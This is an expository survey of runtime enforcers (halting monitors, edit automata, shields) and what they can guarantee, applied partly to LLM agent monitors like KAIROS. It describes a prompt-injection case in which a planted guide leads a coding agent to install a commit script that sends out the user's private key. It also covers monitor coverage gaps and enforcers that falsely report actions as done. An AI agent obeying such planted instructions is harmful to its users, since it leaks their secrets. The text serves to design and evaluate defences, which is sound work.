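# Runtime enforcers that edit an agent's actions, and what they can guarantee

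## What a runtime enforcer does and how its success is judged

A runtime enforcer intercepts each action a program attempts, checks it, and decides what takes effect. Firewalls, virtual machines and operating systems all contain enforcers of some sort. The controlled program, here called the agent, may be an ordinary application, the controller of a machine, a system that learns by trial and error, or an assistant built on a large language model that reads files and sends messages for its user. The action the agent attempts is the proposed action, and the action that takes effect after the enforcer's decision is the executed action.

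Much of an enforcer's appeal is that it works without an explanation of why the agent acts as it does. Nobody can fully verify the inner workings of a language model, or even of a complicated chip, but a short list of rules about outward actions is manageable.

### Five responses to one bad action

Suppose an assistant handles a firm's invoices and proposes three actions in order: read file, send email, delete file. Under the firm's rules, once the assistant has read a file, it may not send an email until a log entry for that email exists. The assistant has proposed no log entry, so the email would break the rule. The enforcer can respond in several ways.

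| Response | What reaches the world |
|---|---|
| Halt the assistant | read file |
| Drop the email | read file, delete file |
| Add the missing action | read file, write log entry, send email, delete file |
| Replace the email | read file, save draft, delete file |
| Hold the email until later | read file, delete file, then the email if a log entry appears |

All five outcomes obey the rule, but they leave the firm in quite different positions. Dropping the email may be the worst, because the assistant goes on to delete a file it might have kept if it had known the email was never sent. Holding the email works only if it can wait and the enforcer has kept a copy of any attachments.

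Researchers have studied these responses over some 25 years. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) analysed monitors that can only halt a program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) treated the monitor as an editor that can suppress actions and insert new ones. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker named the machine with both powers an edit automaton and worked out what it can enforce in a series of papers up to 2009. An edit automaton can also replace an action by suppressing it and inserting another, or hold an action by suppressing it and inserting it later. In hardware engineering, *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shield, a small component that software computes in advance from a few critical rules. A circuit has to produce an output at every tick, so a shield can neither halt nor wait and must correct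 a bad output immediately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) then applied shields to programs that learn from rewards.

Enforcers for language-model agents followed in 2025 and 2026. An early one, *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), lets users write rules that stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the model re-examine its plan. For instance, if a user asks the agent to send Bob $100, a rule can make it pause for confirmation unless Bob is a verified family member. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) blocks a non-compliant call and sends back advice, such as the step the agent skipped or a corrected set of arguments.

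*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of why an enforcer should be able to hold an action. A coding agent is setting up a software project, and a guide written by an attacker instructs it to install a script that will run at every commit (whenever the agent saves a version of its work). Many honest projects install such scripts, so an enforcer that must allow or refuse the write at once will either break ordinary set-ups or let the attack in. KAIROS instead puts the write into a copy of the files that only the agent can see and lets the agent carry on. When the agent commits, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The policy forbids that transfer, so KAIROS blocks it and discards the script before it has touched the real project.

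### Traces and the rules about them

A trace is the sequence of actions in one run. "Read file, send email, delete file" is a trace of three actions, and a web server that never shuts down would produce an infinite one. The enforcer turns a proposed trace into an executed trace. A policy is the rule to be enforced, given as the set *P* of traces it allows.

A policy *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite prefix (an opening stretch) such that no trace beginning with that prefix lies in *P*. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that handles email and payments and must send nothing further after the user revokes access. A single email sent after the revocation violates the policy, and no later action can undo the violation. The firm's log rule is also a safety property.

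A policy *P* is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation in *P*. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of guaranteed service, where every request eventually gets a response. However long a client has waited, the response might still come next, so no finite trace proves a violation, and an enforcer that waits for proof before acting will never act.

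Many real rules combine safety and liveness. The 2003 report *Edit Automata*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, gives the example of a program that must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it. A program that has gone eight steps without a release violates the rule if it stops there, but it can still comply by releasing the resource on the ninth step. After eleven steps without a release, the violation can't be repaired. Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every policy on single traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

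The difference matters in practice for an enforcer that can only refuse. The travel manual in Anand and colleagues' work forbids any booking before a distance check, forbids flights for distances under 500 km, and requires that the agent eventually book the trip the user asked for. An agent that checks the distance and then does nothing satisfies both prohibitions. The enforcer can refuse to let the agent finish while the booking is outstanding, but it cannot make the agent book the trip. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes the same limit in a gate that refuses bad bookings and lets the conversation continue, where the remaining failures are omissions.

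### Rules that no single run can settle

Some rules cannot be checked from a single trace, and firms care a great deal about one of them, the rule against leaking confidential information. Suppose an assistant reads the salary file and then emails a colleague to propose a meeting at three. Whether the email leaks anything depends on what the assistant would have written if the salaries had been different. The email is harmless if the assistant would have proposed three o'clock anyway, but not if the hour encodes a digit of the director's pay. The trace is identical in both cases, so an enforcer that sees only this trace cannot tell them apart.

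Schneider concluded in 2000 that whether information flows from one variable to another depends partly on the values that the second takes in other possible runs, and that a monitor observes only the current run. Clarkson and Schneider later called policies on whole sets of traces hyperproperties. Secrecy is one example. Another is a requirement that the mean response time over all runs be under one second, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough. Requiring a mean under one second in each run would be a rule about single runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025), a more recent overview, makes the same point.

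In practice, enforcers substitute a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading a file. If the ban covers every way of sending, it prevents the leak. But it also blocks harmless messages, such as a meeting invitation, and any judgement of whether the enforcer works should take that into account.

### Soundness and preservation

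Soundness and preservation have been the standard criteria for judging enforcers since the early papers on edit automata. An enforcer is sound if the executed trace obeys the policy whatever the agent proposes. It satisfies preservation if it keeps the meaning of runs that already obey the policy.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. As Ligatti and colleagues pointed out, an enforcer that outputs nothing is sound for any policy that permits doing nothing, but it is useless. Bloem and colleagues give a more concrete example, a controller for the traffic lights where a highway meets a farm road. The two lights must never be green together, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield could satisfy these rules by keeping both lights red permanently. Preservation alone is just as easy, since an enforcer that passes everything through alters no valid run but prevents no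 violations.

How much an enforcer can change a valid run without changing its meaning depends on the system. The strictest test requires the enforcer to pass each action of a valid run before it examines the next one, which suits interactive programs that need a response before they can continue. A looser test accepts any output equivalent to the original. For example, closing a file twice is usually equivalent to closing it once, and the order in which a program opens two files may not matter. An enforcer that delays a valid action fails the strict test but may still pass the looser one.

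Preservation also places no limit on how the enforcer changes runs that break the rule. Once the agent has proposed a bad trace, the two criteria permit the enforcer to turn it into any valid trace, including an empty one. Shields are designed to meet a further requirement called "minimum interference", which allows the shield to deviate from the agent's actions only when it must, and then as little as possible.

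Experiments show why the second criterion matters. Hempel and colleagues ran KAIROS on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office-like tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. A strict version that refused every action not clearly allowed by the policy completed 42.7% of the harmless tasks. A version that held doubtful actions and decided later completed 85.1%, about the same as an agent with no enforcer. The success rate of attacks did not differ measurably between the two versions. In tests by Wang and colleagues on a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous action, and the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%.

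### Preservation is not disclosure

The enforcement literature calls preservation "transparency", which can mislead new readers because a transparent system usually means one that tells people what it does. Here, the term means that the mechanism must "operate invisibly" on valid runs, as Ligatti and colleagues put it. Telling the agent, the user or an overseer that an action was changed is a separate matter, better called disclosure.

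An enforcer can meet both formal criteria without disclosing its edits. In the earlier invoice example, the enforcer could save the email as a draft but report to the assistant that it was sent. The assistant would then repeat this to the user, who would falsely believe the email was sent. Soundness would still hold because the executed trace obeys the log rule, and preservation would not apply because the proposed trace broke that rule.

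Actual systems differ in whether they tell the agent about an intervention, sometimes within a single design. KAIROS informs the agent when it permanently refuses an action, but while it holds a network request, the agent keeps working with a placeholder reply. In 2000, Schneider considered whether a monitor should notify the program instead of terminating it. He found that allowing notification would not change which policies such monitors can enforce, but requiring it would leave fewer enforceable policies, because a notified program keeps running and some policies leave it no permitted next step.

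### What every guarantee takes for granted

A proof that an enforcer is sound holds only under certain conditions. The 2003 report by Ligatti and colleagues lists the main ones: the enforcer must observe the relevant actions and be able to change them, and the agent must not be able to corrupt the enforcer.

An enforcer can have trouble observing every relevant action. A ban on sending messages covers only the ways of sending that the enforcer knows about, and Schneider warned that some of these lie buried deep in a system. *Governed MCP* (2026), which places checks on an agent's tools inside an operating-system kernel, withdraws an earlier claim of full coverage of 123 paths from agent to system. A new count found 59 paths, 43 of them under control. Of the other 16, ten only read metadata or touched no resource, and six were real gaps.

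An enforcer may be unable to prevent a violation even when it observes everything the program does. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but no monitor can guarantee it by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the halt. Halting is enough if the limit is a number of execution steps. Inserting actions can also be impossible. Bauer and colleagues describe two parties who must exchange signed documents. If one signs and the other does not, the enforcer cannot supply the missing signature without the private key.

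The usual protection against tampering is to keep the enforcer's code and memory where the agent cannot write to them. Hempel and colleagues run the agent in a small virtual machine with the monitor outside it, but they must still assume that the agent cannot escape the machine and that the host computer is trustworthy. An enforcer can also go wrong without tampering if the facts it relies on are false. *Agenra* (2026), a system for authorising agents' tool calls, has a partly machine-proved core, but a compromised address book can give it the wrong recipient even when the monitor follows its rule exactly.

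Ray's assistant must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. A program can check the list exactly, but only a fallible judge can say whether a text contains personal data. A proof of soundness therefore shows that the enforcer acts correctly on the judge's verdicts, not that personal data stays private. Hempel and colleagues make the same distinction for their own system. They guarantee that no action takes effect before the monitor releases it, but the monitor relies partly on a language model's judgement to decide which actions to release, so they tested how well it works. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.0% to 2.7%.

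## The apple market: a rule that editing can enforce and stopping cannot

In their 2003 report, Ligatti and colleagues used a simplified apple market to show what an enforcer gains from being able to edit. The agent is a buyer whose main actions are `take(n)`, which acquires n apples, and `pay(n)`, which pays for n apples. It can also take harmless actions such as browsing. A buyer that takes n apples must pay for n, either before or after taking them. A run is invalid if it ends with unpaid apples or with a payment and no apples. Because order doesn't matter, the sequences `take(1); pay(1)` and `pay(1); take(1)` count as equivalent.

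Suppose the buyer begins with take(1), and the enforcer can only accept the action or halt the buyer. If the enforcer accepts and the buyer then stops, the executed trace is take(1) with no payment, which breaks soundness. If the enforcer halts a buyer that was about to pay, it reduces the valid run take(1); pay(1) to an empty trace, which breaks preservation. A better halting rule would not help, because the honest buyer and the thief have done the same thing so far. A buyer that begins with pay(1) causes the same problem.

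An enforcer that can edit actions upholds the rule simply by holding the apple back until the payment arrives, then letting both actions through together.

### Why halting can only enforce safety properties

Schneider had shown in 2000 that halting monitors run into this problem with every policy that is not a safety property. A halting monitor sees only one run, so whether a run is valid must depend on that run alone. The monitor cannot see the future, and the program may stop at any moment, so it must block a run that is invalid so far, even if some continuation would have made it valid. It can therefore enforce a policy only if no invalid run has a valid continuation. The monitor also has to halt at a particular step, so every invalid run must already be invalid after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

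One of Schneider's examples, a shop that owes a service to each customer who has paid, is close to the apple market. A monitor can enforce the rule that once a customer has paid, the shop does nothing except serve that customer. It does this by halting the shop before any other action. But the shop can comply with the rule by taking the money and shutting down. A guarantee that paying customers get served is not a safety property, so no halting monitor can provide it.

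Halting monitors do have the practical advantage of combining easily. Cutting a run short never breaks a safety property, so a firm can run several halting monitors side by side, each with its own rule, and the executed trace will obey all the rules. Editing enforcers need more care, because an action that one inserts may break another's rule.

### What truncation automata enforce

A truncation automaton is the formal version of a halting monitor. It has a set of states, a starting state and a transition function. Given the current state and the next proposed action, the function returns either a new state, which lets the action take effect, or "halt", which blocks that action and every later one. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves the automaton into the second state, where any attempt to send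 a message makes the function return "halt".

In 2005 Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, worked out which policies these automata can enforce when runs may go on forever. Their strictest test requires every valid run to come out unchanged, action for action. Under that test, a truncation automaton can enforce a policy *P* if and only if:

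- *P* is a safety property;
- *P* allows the empty run, in which the agent does nothing; and
- a program can decide, for any finite run, whether *P* allows it.

They call a policy "reasonable" if it meets the last two conditions.

The proof starts with a policy that meets all three conditions and builds an automaton whose state is the run so far. When the agent proposes an action, the automaton checks whether the run would be valid with that action added, accepts the action if so, and halts if not. Every finite prefix of the executed run is therefore valid. An infinite executed run is valid too, because under a safety property every invalid infinite run has an invalid finite prefix. So the automaton is sound. It also leaves valid runs unchanged, because it halts only when the next action would create an invalid prefix, and under a safety property an invalid prefix has no valid continuation.

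For the other direction, suppose a truncation automaton enforces some policy *P*. If the agent does nothing, the executed trace is empty, so *P* must allow the empty run. The automaton must halt somewhere in any invalid run, or the whole run would take effect. It will also halt at the same place in every other run that starts with the same actions, up to and including the one that triggered the halt. None of those runs comes out unchanged, so none of them can be valid. Every invalid run therefore has a finite prefix with no valid continuation, which is the definition of a safety property. The automaton also provides a way to test whether a finite run is valid, by feeding it the run and checking whether all of it comes out.

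The condition about the empty run excludes only one safety property, the one that forbids every run. Every run continues the empty run, so a safety property that forbids the empty run forbids every other run too.

The market rule fails the first condition, since take(1) is invalid but take(1); pay(1) is valid.

### Editing with two rules

An edit automaton also has states and a transition function. Its function returns a new state together with either an action to insert or nothing, which gives two rules:

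- **Insert:** the automaton outputs an action and leaves the agent's proposed action waiting.
- **Suppress:** the automaton removes the proposed action and outputs nothing.

Every other response is a combination of these.

| Response to a proposed action *a* | How the automaton produces it |
|---|---|
| Accept *a* | insert *a*, then suppress the original |
| Halt the agent | suppress *a* and every later action |
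| Replace *a* with *b* | insert *b*, then suppress *a* |
| Delay *a* | suppress *a*, record it in the state, and insert it when a later action arrives |

Both rules apply only when the agent proposes an action, so once the agent stops, the automaton can do nothing. It cannot release a held action an hour later, or complete a deal the buyer has abandoned. Whatever has taken effect by then must already be valid.

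The market automaton uses its state to record the deal in progress, so it has infinitely many states, because n can be any number. It handles the run pay(1); take(1) as follows.

| Step | Waiting action | What the automaton does | Executed trace so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay(1) | suppresses it and records a prepayment for one apple | empty |
| 2 | take(1) | inserts take(1) | take(1) |
| 3 | take(1) | inserts pay(1) | take(1); pay(1) |
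| 4 | take(1) | suppresses the original and clears the record | take(1); pay(1) |

After step 2, the executed trace briefly contains an apple that has not been paid for. The buyer cannot exploit this, because the automaton inserts the payment before it reads another action.

The automaton has also reversed the order of the buyer's actions, which is acceptable here because the two orders are equivalent. If the buyer pays, browses and then takes the apple, the automaton lets the browsing through immediately, and the executed trace is browse; take(1); pay(1). This preserves the run's meaning only if browsing before paying is equivalent to browsing afterward.

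If the buyer takes an apple before paying, the automaton suppresses take(1) and waits for pay(1) as the next action. In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) later returned to the question of what should happen if the buyer does something else.

The technique comes from databases. A database that transfers money between accounts must carry out both halves of the transfer or neither. It can do this by keeping a log of intended changes and applying them only when the transaction is complete. The market automaton's record of suppressed actions is such a log. An edit automaton cannot take back an action it has already output, so there are no refunds once the deal has gone through.

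### When dropping or inserting is enough

Some rules don't require an enforcer that can both drop and add actions. Ligatti and colleagues defined suppression automata, which can drop actions or halt the agent, and insertion automata, which can add actions or halt the agent. Each type can enforce rules that the other cannot.

The paper's example for suppression is a system that requires users to authenticate when they log in. An unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated login alone. When a user attempts an unauthenticated login, a suppression automaton drops it. If the user then logs in properly, the result is equivalent to the original sequence, and if not, nobody has logged in. An insertion automaton can't enforce this rule. If it added an authenticated login and the user then supplied one anyway, there would be two, which in this system is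 not equivalent to one.

The example for insertion is the San Francisco cable car. A passenger must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding, and may board only once. If a passenger boards without first showing a ticket, an insertion automaton inserts the action of showing it to the driver before the boarding. If the passenger shows it again later, the repetition is harmless. A suppression automaton cannot enforce this rule, because a passenger it allows to board may never show a ticket, and it may block a passenger who would have shown one after boarding.

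Dropping works for an action that a valid run can do without, and inserting works for an action that is harmless to repeat. A payment for apples fits neither case, because the enforcer has to let it through exactly once and at the right time, which requires both dropping and inserting.

### The renewal theorem

The market automaton suggests a general method of holding back all actions until the run so far is valid, then releasing them. When runs can be infinite, this method works for a class of policies that Ligatti and colleagues named infinite renewal properties in 2005. A policy is a renewal property if an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. This means that a valid infinite run always reaches another valid prefix, while an invalid one eventually stops reaching them. The definition does not restrict finite runs.

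The market rule fits this definition. A buyer that shops forever, one deal at a time, reaches a valid point at the end of every deal. If the buyer takes an apple and then browses forever without paying, the run never reaches a valid point again, and the infinite run is invalid.

The renewal theorem states that some edit automaton can enforce any reasonable renewal property, with every valid run coming out unchanged. The automaton keeps two records, the whole run that the agent has proposed so far and the part of it that it is still holding. For each new action, it does the following:

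1. It tests whether the proposed run, including the new action, is valid. A program can do this because the policy is reasonable.
2. If the run is not valid, the automaton suppresses the new action and adds it to the held part.
3. If the run is valid, the automaton inserts all the held actions in their original order, followed by the new one. It then suppresses the original and starts again with nothing held.

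After each action, the executed trace is the longest valid prefix of what the agent has proposed. The output of a finite run is therefore always valid, and if the whole run is valid, the output is the whole run. In a valid infinite run, every valid prefix is followed by a longer one, so the automaton eventually releases every action it holds. An invalid infinite run has a longest valid prefix, and the automaton releases nothing after it, so the executed trace is finite and valid.

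Every safety property is also a renewal property, because under a safety property all prefixes of a valid run are valid, and an invalid infinite run has only finitely many valid prefixes. An editing enforcer can therefore enforce everything that a halting enforcer can, as well as some liveness properties.

One of these is a rule that an agent that takes any action must eventually carry out an audit. The rule is a liveness property because adding an audit makes any finite run valid. To enforce it, the automaton holds every action until the agent carries out the audit. If the agent works all day and audits in the evening, none of its actions take effect until the evening. After the audit, the run can no longer become invalid, so the automaton passes each action as it arrives.

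Other renewal properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Ligatti and colleagues describe a system in which a user may request credentials any number of times and then log in, repeating this cycle forever, but may never log in as "root", the account with full control of the machine. A run is invalid while the user has requested credentials but not logged in, but logging in repairs it, so the rule is not a safety property. Nothing can repair a run after a root login, so the rule is not a liveness property either. But the recipe works, because an infinite run is valid exactly when it completes infinitely many permitted cycles.

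### Feigned acceptance

A buyer may want to see its apple before it pays. If the enforcer suppresses take(1) and returns nothing, such a buyer will wait forever and never make the payment that would have released the apple. The enforcer therefore has to reply as if the buyer had taken the apple. Ligatti and colleagues say that the monitor "feigns to the target" that it is accepting the requests, until it can confirm that the whole sequence is valid. A virtual machine can do this by carrying out a program's actions internally and making them visible outside only later. The private copy of the project files in KAIROS serves the same purpose.

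The renewal theorem omits these replies and treats the agent's proposed run as a fixed sequence, which the enforcer reads one action at a time. For a real agent, this is accurate only if the feigned reply leads to the same next action as a genuine one would. A feigned apple may well meet this condition, but a feigned email does not if the agent's next step depends on the recipient's answer. The enforcer cannot wait for that answer before deciding whether to send the email, because the recipient can answer only after it is sent.

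Editing has no advantage over stopping if the enforcer cannot delay actions. Ligatti and colleagues proved this in 2003 for edit automata that must pass each action of a valid run before examining the next. If the agent may propose any sequence of actions, such an automaton can enforce only safety properties, just like a truncation automaton. In the apple market, the enforcer cannot pass take(1) immediately, because the buyer may stop there without paying. But if it does anything else, it fails on the valid run take(1); pay(1), where it must pass take(1) before examining pay(1).

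In a footnote to the 2000 paper, Schneider describes a monitor that replaces an unacceptable step with an acceptable one, and considers it not materially different from a monitor that halts. The 2003 result confirms this for an enforcer that must respond to every action immediately. Replacing actions may be much more useful than halting, but it does not let such an enforcer guarantee any additional policies while leaving valid runs alone.

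An enforcer that cannot delay can do more if something else already restricts the agent. Suppose a preprocessing tool has added an instruction to close all files at every point where the program can exit. Even a halting monitor can then let the program open a file, because the program is certain to close it. In another of the 2003 examples, every program acquires a resource, uses it at most twice and releases it, and the operator later needs to reduce the limit to one use. Halting a program at its second use would leave the resource unreleased. A suppression automaton can drop the second use and let the release go ahead. An insertion automaton can insert the release itself and then halt the program.

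### Rules that fall outside the theorem

Many systems need a rule that an agent must eventually close every resource it opens. With one resource, the rule works like the one in the apple market, with opening and closing in place of taking and paying. With two resources, the rule is no longer a renewal property. A counterexample is the infinite run o1; o2; c1; o1; c2; o2; c1; o1; and so on, where o1 and o2 open resources 1 and 2, and c1 and c2 close them.

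| Action | Resources open afterwards |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1 |
| o2 | 1 and 2 |
| c1 | 2 |
| o1 | 1 and 2 |
| c2 | 1 |
| o2 | 1 and 2 |
| c1 | 2, and the pattern repeats |

The agent closes each resource soon after opening it, so the infinite run is valid. But after every action, at least one resource is still open, so the only valid prefix is the empty one. An enforcer following the recipe would therefore hold back every action forever and output nothing, even though the run is valid.

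A cleverer automaton would fail too. Because this infinite run is valid, preservation requires the automaton to output all of it, so its output at every step must be a prefix of the run. That output must also be valid, since the agent may stop after any action. Only the empty prefix is valid, so the automaton can never output anything and therefore cannot preserve the run.

The market would have the same problem if buyers could always take the next apple before paying for the previous one. The market automaton prevents this by allowing only one open deal at a time.

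A deadline does not help by itself either. In the run above, the agent closes every resource within three or four steps, so the run would also satisfy a rule that required the agent to close each resource within ten steps. Its nonempty prefixes would still violate that rule, because each of them leaves something open. Halting can enforce a weaker rule, that no resource may stay open for more than ten steps of a run, because this is a safety property. The weaker rule allows a run to end before the ten steps are up, so the agent may stop, or the enforcer may halt it, with a resource still open.

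Termination, the requirement that a program eventually stop, fails for the opposite reason. Every finite run is valid and every infinite run is invalid, so an invalid infinite run has infinitely many valid prefixes. The agent might be finished after any action, so by that point the enforcer must have released everything the agent proposed. If the agent never finishes, the enforcer releases an infinite run, which is invalid. A fixed limit on the number of steps would be a safety property and easy to enforce, but it would also cut off programs that would have stopped a little later.

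Edit automata can enforce slightly more than the renewal theorem covers. The exception arises when the automaton can tell from a finite prefix that only one valid continuation exists and that it is infinite. Suppose a device must signal forever once someone has switched it on, so the policy allows only the empty run and the infinite run start; beat; beat; beat, and so on. The infinite run has no valid prefix except the empty one, so this is not a renewal property. The automaton can still enforce it by inserting start when the agent proposes it, then inserting beats forever without reading more input. If the agent was going to send the beats forever, its run comes out unchanged, and if not, its run was invalid and the automaton has replaced it with a valid one. Ligatti and colleagues included this eager insertion in their exact characterisation of what edit automata can enforce, but judged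 that it adds little.

### Why finite runs make everything look enforceable

In their 2003 report, Ligatti and colleagues considered only finite runs, on the grounds that even web servers and operating systems stop eventually. They proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable policy on these runs. The recipe is the same, and the proof doesn't need the renewal condition, which restricts only infinite runs.

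The result is correct, but the guarantee is weaker than it seems. The agent with two resources could work in the overlapping pattern for a month and then close both. That run is finite and valid, but its first valid point after the start comes with the last action, so the enforcer holds a month of work and carries it all out at the end. If the agent crashes a day before the end, none of its work takes effect. The enforcer meets both formal criteria in either case, but few operators would accept it.

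Considering only finite runs also avoids the difficulty of some policies instead of solving it. Termination, for example, becomes trivial because every run is assumed to end. In 2005 Ligatti and colleagues wrote that their earlier model "did not accurately capture the capabilities of real systems", and extended the theory to runs that may never end. The distinction between one resource and two appears only in the extended theory. It matters in practice for long runs, because an enforcer that waits for points at which everything is in order will hold actions for a long time if the agent's work seldom reaches them.

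### How much the meaning of "equivalent" matters

The renewal theorem requires an enforcer to leave valid runs unchanged. The market automaton fails this requirement because it turns `pay(1); take(1)` into `take(1); pay(1)`. It meets only a looser requirement, that the output be equivalent to the valid input. The person who models the system decides which runs are equivalent, and an enforcer can guarantee more policies under a looser equivalence relation.

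Treating some action sequences as equivalent lets even an enforcer that can only halt a program enforce some rules that are not safety properties. In one of the 2003 examples, a program can only open and close a login window. It must begin by closing the window, and may then open and close it again any number of times, which counts as equivalent to closing it once. This is not a safety property, because `close; open` is invalid but `close; open; close` is valid. A truncation automaton can still enforce it by accepting the first `close` and then halting the program, because every valid continuation would have been equivalent to that one action.

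A looser relation can also make the rule about two resources enforceable. Suppose the order of actions on resource 1 relative to actions on resource 2 doesn't matter. An edit automaton can then hold the actions on each resource separately and release o1; c1 as soon as the agent closes resource 1. The run in the table becomes o1; c1; o2; c2; o1; c1 and so on, with at most one resource open at a time. This is fine for two unrelated files but wrong for an agent that needs both open at once to copy data from one to the other.

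Ligatti and colleagues found it hard to describe precisely what edit automata can enforce under an arbitrary equivalence relation. Their general theorem more or less restates how the automata work. They require only that the relation be an equivalence in the mathematical sense and that it never treat a valid run as equivalent to an invalid one.

These requirements allow a relation that makes every reasonable policy enforceable. Let two runs count as equivalent whenever both are valid or both are invalid, which satisfies both requirements. An enforcer that outputs nothing is sound for every reasonable policy, and preservation holds because every valid run is equivalent to the empty run. This enforcer handles termination and any number of overlapping resources, and so does a truncation automaton that halts the agent at its first action.

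A proof of preservation is therefore only as informative as the equivalence relation it uses. Under this relation, a buyer that pays for and receives an apple is equivalent to one that never entered the market.

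## The apple market again: what happens to buyers who break the rule

Suppose a buyer takes an apple, browses, and never pays. Soundness and preservation let the enforcer replace this run with any valid one. It can output nothing, or let only the browsing through. It can even output `take(50); pay(50)`, a valid run in which the buyer takes and pays for fifty apples.

*A Modular Pipeline for Optimal Enforcement of Security Properties at Runtime* (Taleb, Hallé and Khoury, 2023) gives the example of a program that must eventually close every file it opens. The program handles several files properly but leaves the last one open. An enforcer could add the missing close, or delete the last opening and whatever the program did with that file. Under the standard definition, it could also delete all the program's actions on the files it handled properly, or add events unrelated to what the program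 proposed.

### Two automata for one rule

The early papers on edit automata contain a hand-drawn market automaton and a theorem with a recipe for building an automaton from any reasonable policy on finite runs. In 2008 Bielova and Massacci tried, "as an exercise", to use the theorem to prove that the hand-drawn automaton enforces the market rule, but they failed. To find out why, they built part of the automaton that the recipe produces and compared it with the hand-drawn one.

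Bielova and Massacci first had to make the rule precise. In the original description, the automaton issues a warning and aborts the deal if the buyer takes apples and doesn't pay for them immediately. They therefore treat a run as permanently invalid once the buyer follows take(n) with anything except pay(n). A buyer that pays first may still browse before taking the apples.

On valid runs, both automata behave correctly, apart from the harmless reordering of payment and apple. On bad runs, they behave differently from each other, and the hand-drawn automaton also does not do what Bielova and Massacci expected from its description.

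| What the buyer proposes | Expected output | Hand-drawn automaton | Constructed automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2) | warn; browse; pay(2); take(2) | warn; take(2); pay(2) | nothing |
| take(1); pay(2); take(2) | pay(2); take(2) | warn | nothing |
| pay(1); browse; pay(2); take(2); browse | browse; pay(2); take(2); browse | browse; warn | nothing |

In the top row, the buyer tries to take one apple without paying and then buys two properly. The hand-drawn automaton warns the buyer and completes the sale, discarding only the browsing. It does worse in the middle row, where the payment for two apples triggers the warning and the automaton discards that payment along with the aborted deal. When the buyer then takes the two apples, the automaton waits for the payment it discarded.

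Bielova and Massacci marked the bottom row as unclear. The description doesn't specify whether a buyer may make a second prepayment while the first is still open, or what should happen to the first one.

Every output in the table is nevertheless valid, so both automata pass the formal tests.

### Why the constructed automaton outputs nothing

The constructed automaton releases only the longest valid prefix of what the buyer has proposed, and in all three rows that prefix is empty. After take(1); browse, no continuation can make the run valid, so the automaton releases nothing from then on. If a buyer completed ten deals, made one mistake and then completed a thousand more, only the first ten would take effect. The automaton can't warn the buyer either, because it outputs only actions it has read, and buyers don't propose "warn".

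This is close to halting the buyer at the first mistake, but it may be worse in practice. If the enforcer feigns acceptance, as it may have to when it holds actions, the buyer keeps shopping even though none of the later purchases are real.

The damage occurs only because later actions can't repair the violation. If the rule let buyers pay at any time, the buyer in the top row could add pay(1) at the end, and the automaton would release all five actions.

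Bielova and Massacci defined several classes of automata to locate the difference. A late automaton always outputs some prefix of what it has read and holds the rest in order. It can delay actions, but it can't add one, or skip one and output later ones. An all-or-nothing automaton is a late automaton that, each time an action arrives, releases either everything it holds, including the new action, or nothing.

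Neither definition mentions a policy, so automata in both classes can break the market rule. One of the paper's late automata outputs take(1) when given take(1); browse, so an apple is taken without payment. The constructed automaton belongs to a narrower class that Bielova and Massacci call Ligatti automata. These are all-or-nothing automata that output only valid prefixes and release everything whenever the run so far is valid. The hand-drawn automaton isn't late, because it inserts warnings and skips over failed deals. The theorem's proof therefore produces only one special kind of edit automaton, which is different from the kind that the inventors of edit automata drew to illustrate the idea.

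The recipe also needs a separate state for every possible history. For policies that a finite automaton can describe, Bielova and Massacci gave a version with finitely many states and a queue. The enforcer adds each action to the queue and empties the queue into the output when the policy automaton reaches an accepting state. If the policy automaton has no transition for an action, the enforcer enters a dead state and discards that action and all later ones. This version can run on a computer, but it handles bad runs no better than the recipe does, and Bielova and Massacci wrote that for such runs "the only available theoretical fix is amputation".

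Amputation is most alarming when one enforcer monitors many people. *Towards Practical Enforcement Theories* (Bielova, Massacci and Micheletti, 2009) gives the example of a hospital that dispenses drugs. If one doctor forgets to enter a research protocol number, an enforcer built in the standard way blocks every later request.

### Ways to constrain the repair

An obvious remedy is to remove only the actions that violate the policy and keep any valid behaviour around them, as *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) proposes for enforcers that can drop actions. In the market, the enforcer would drop the unpaid take(1) and let browse; pay(2); take(2) through.

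It isn't always clear which action is wrong, though. A buyer that takes one apple and pays for two may have meant to buy either one or two, and the trace is consistent with both.

Bielova and Massacci (2012) consider policies under which a good run consists of repeated iterations, such as one drug request after another. Their enforcer removes each bad iteration whole, so it doesn't have to decide which action was at fault. If each attempted deal counts as an iteration, take(1); browse; pay(2); take(2) becomes pay(2); take(2). The enforcer removes browse, even though it broke no rule, because it was part of the failed attempt. This approach works well for a hospital or a shop, where one request has little to do with the next, but less well for an agent whose tenth step depends on its third.

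The same two researchers had proposed a more general criterion, predictability, in 2011. Like continuity in calculus, it says that a small change to the input should produce only a small change in the output. In a valid run where a buyer makes a hundred purchases of two apples, paying first each time, adding a stray take(1) at the front changes the input by one action.

- The constructed automaton goes from outputting 200 actions to outputting none.
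- The hand-drawn automaton issues one warning and completes 99 purchases. It loses the first payment and then matches each pair of apples with the payment for the next pair.
- An enforcer that drops only the stray take(1) completes all hundred.

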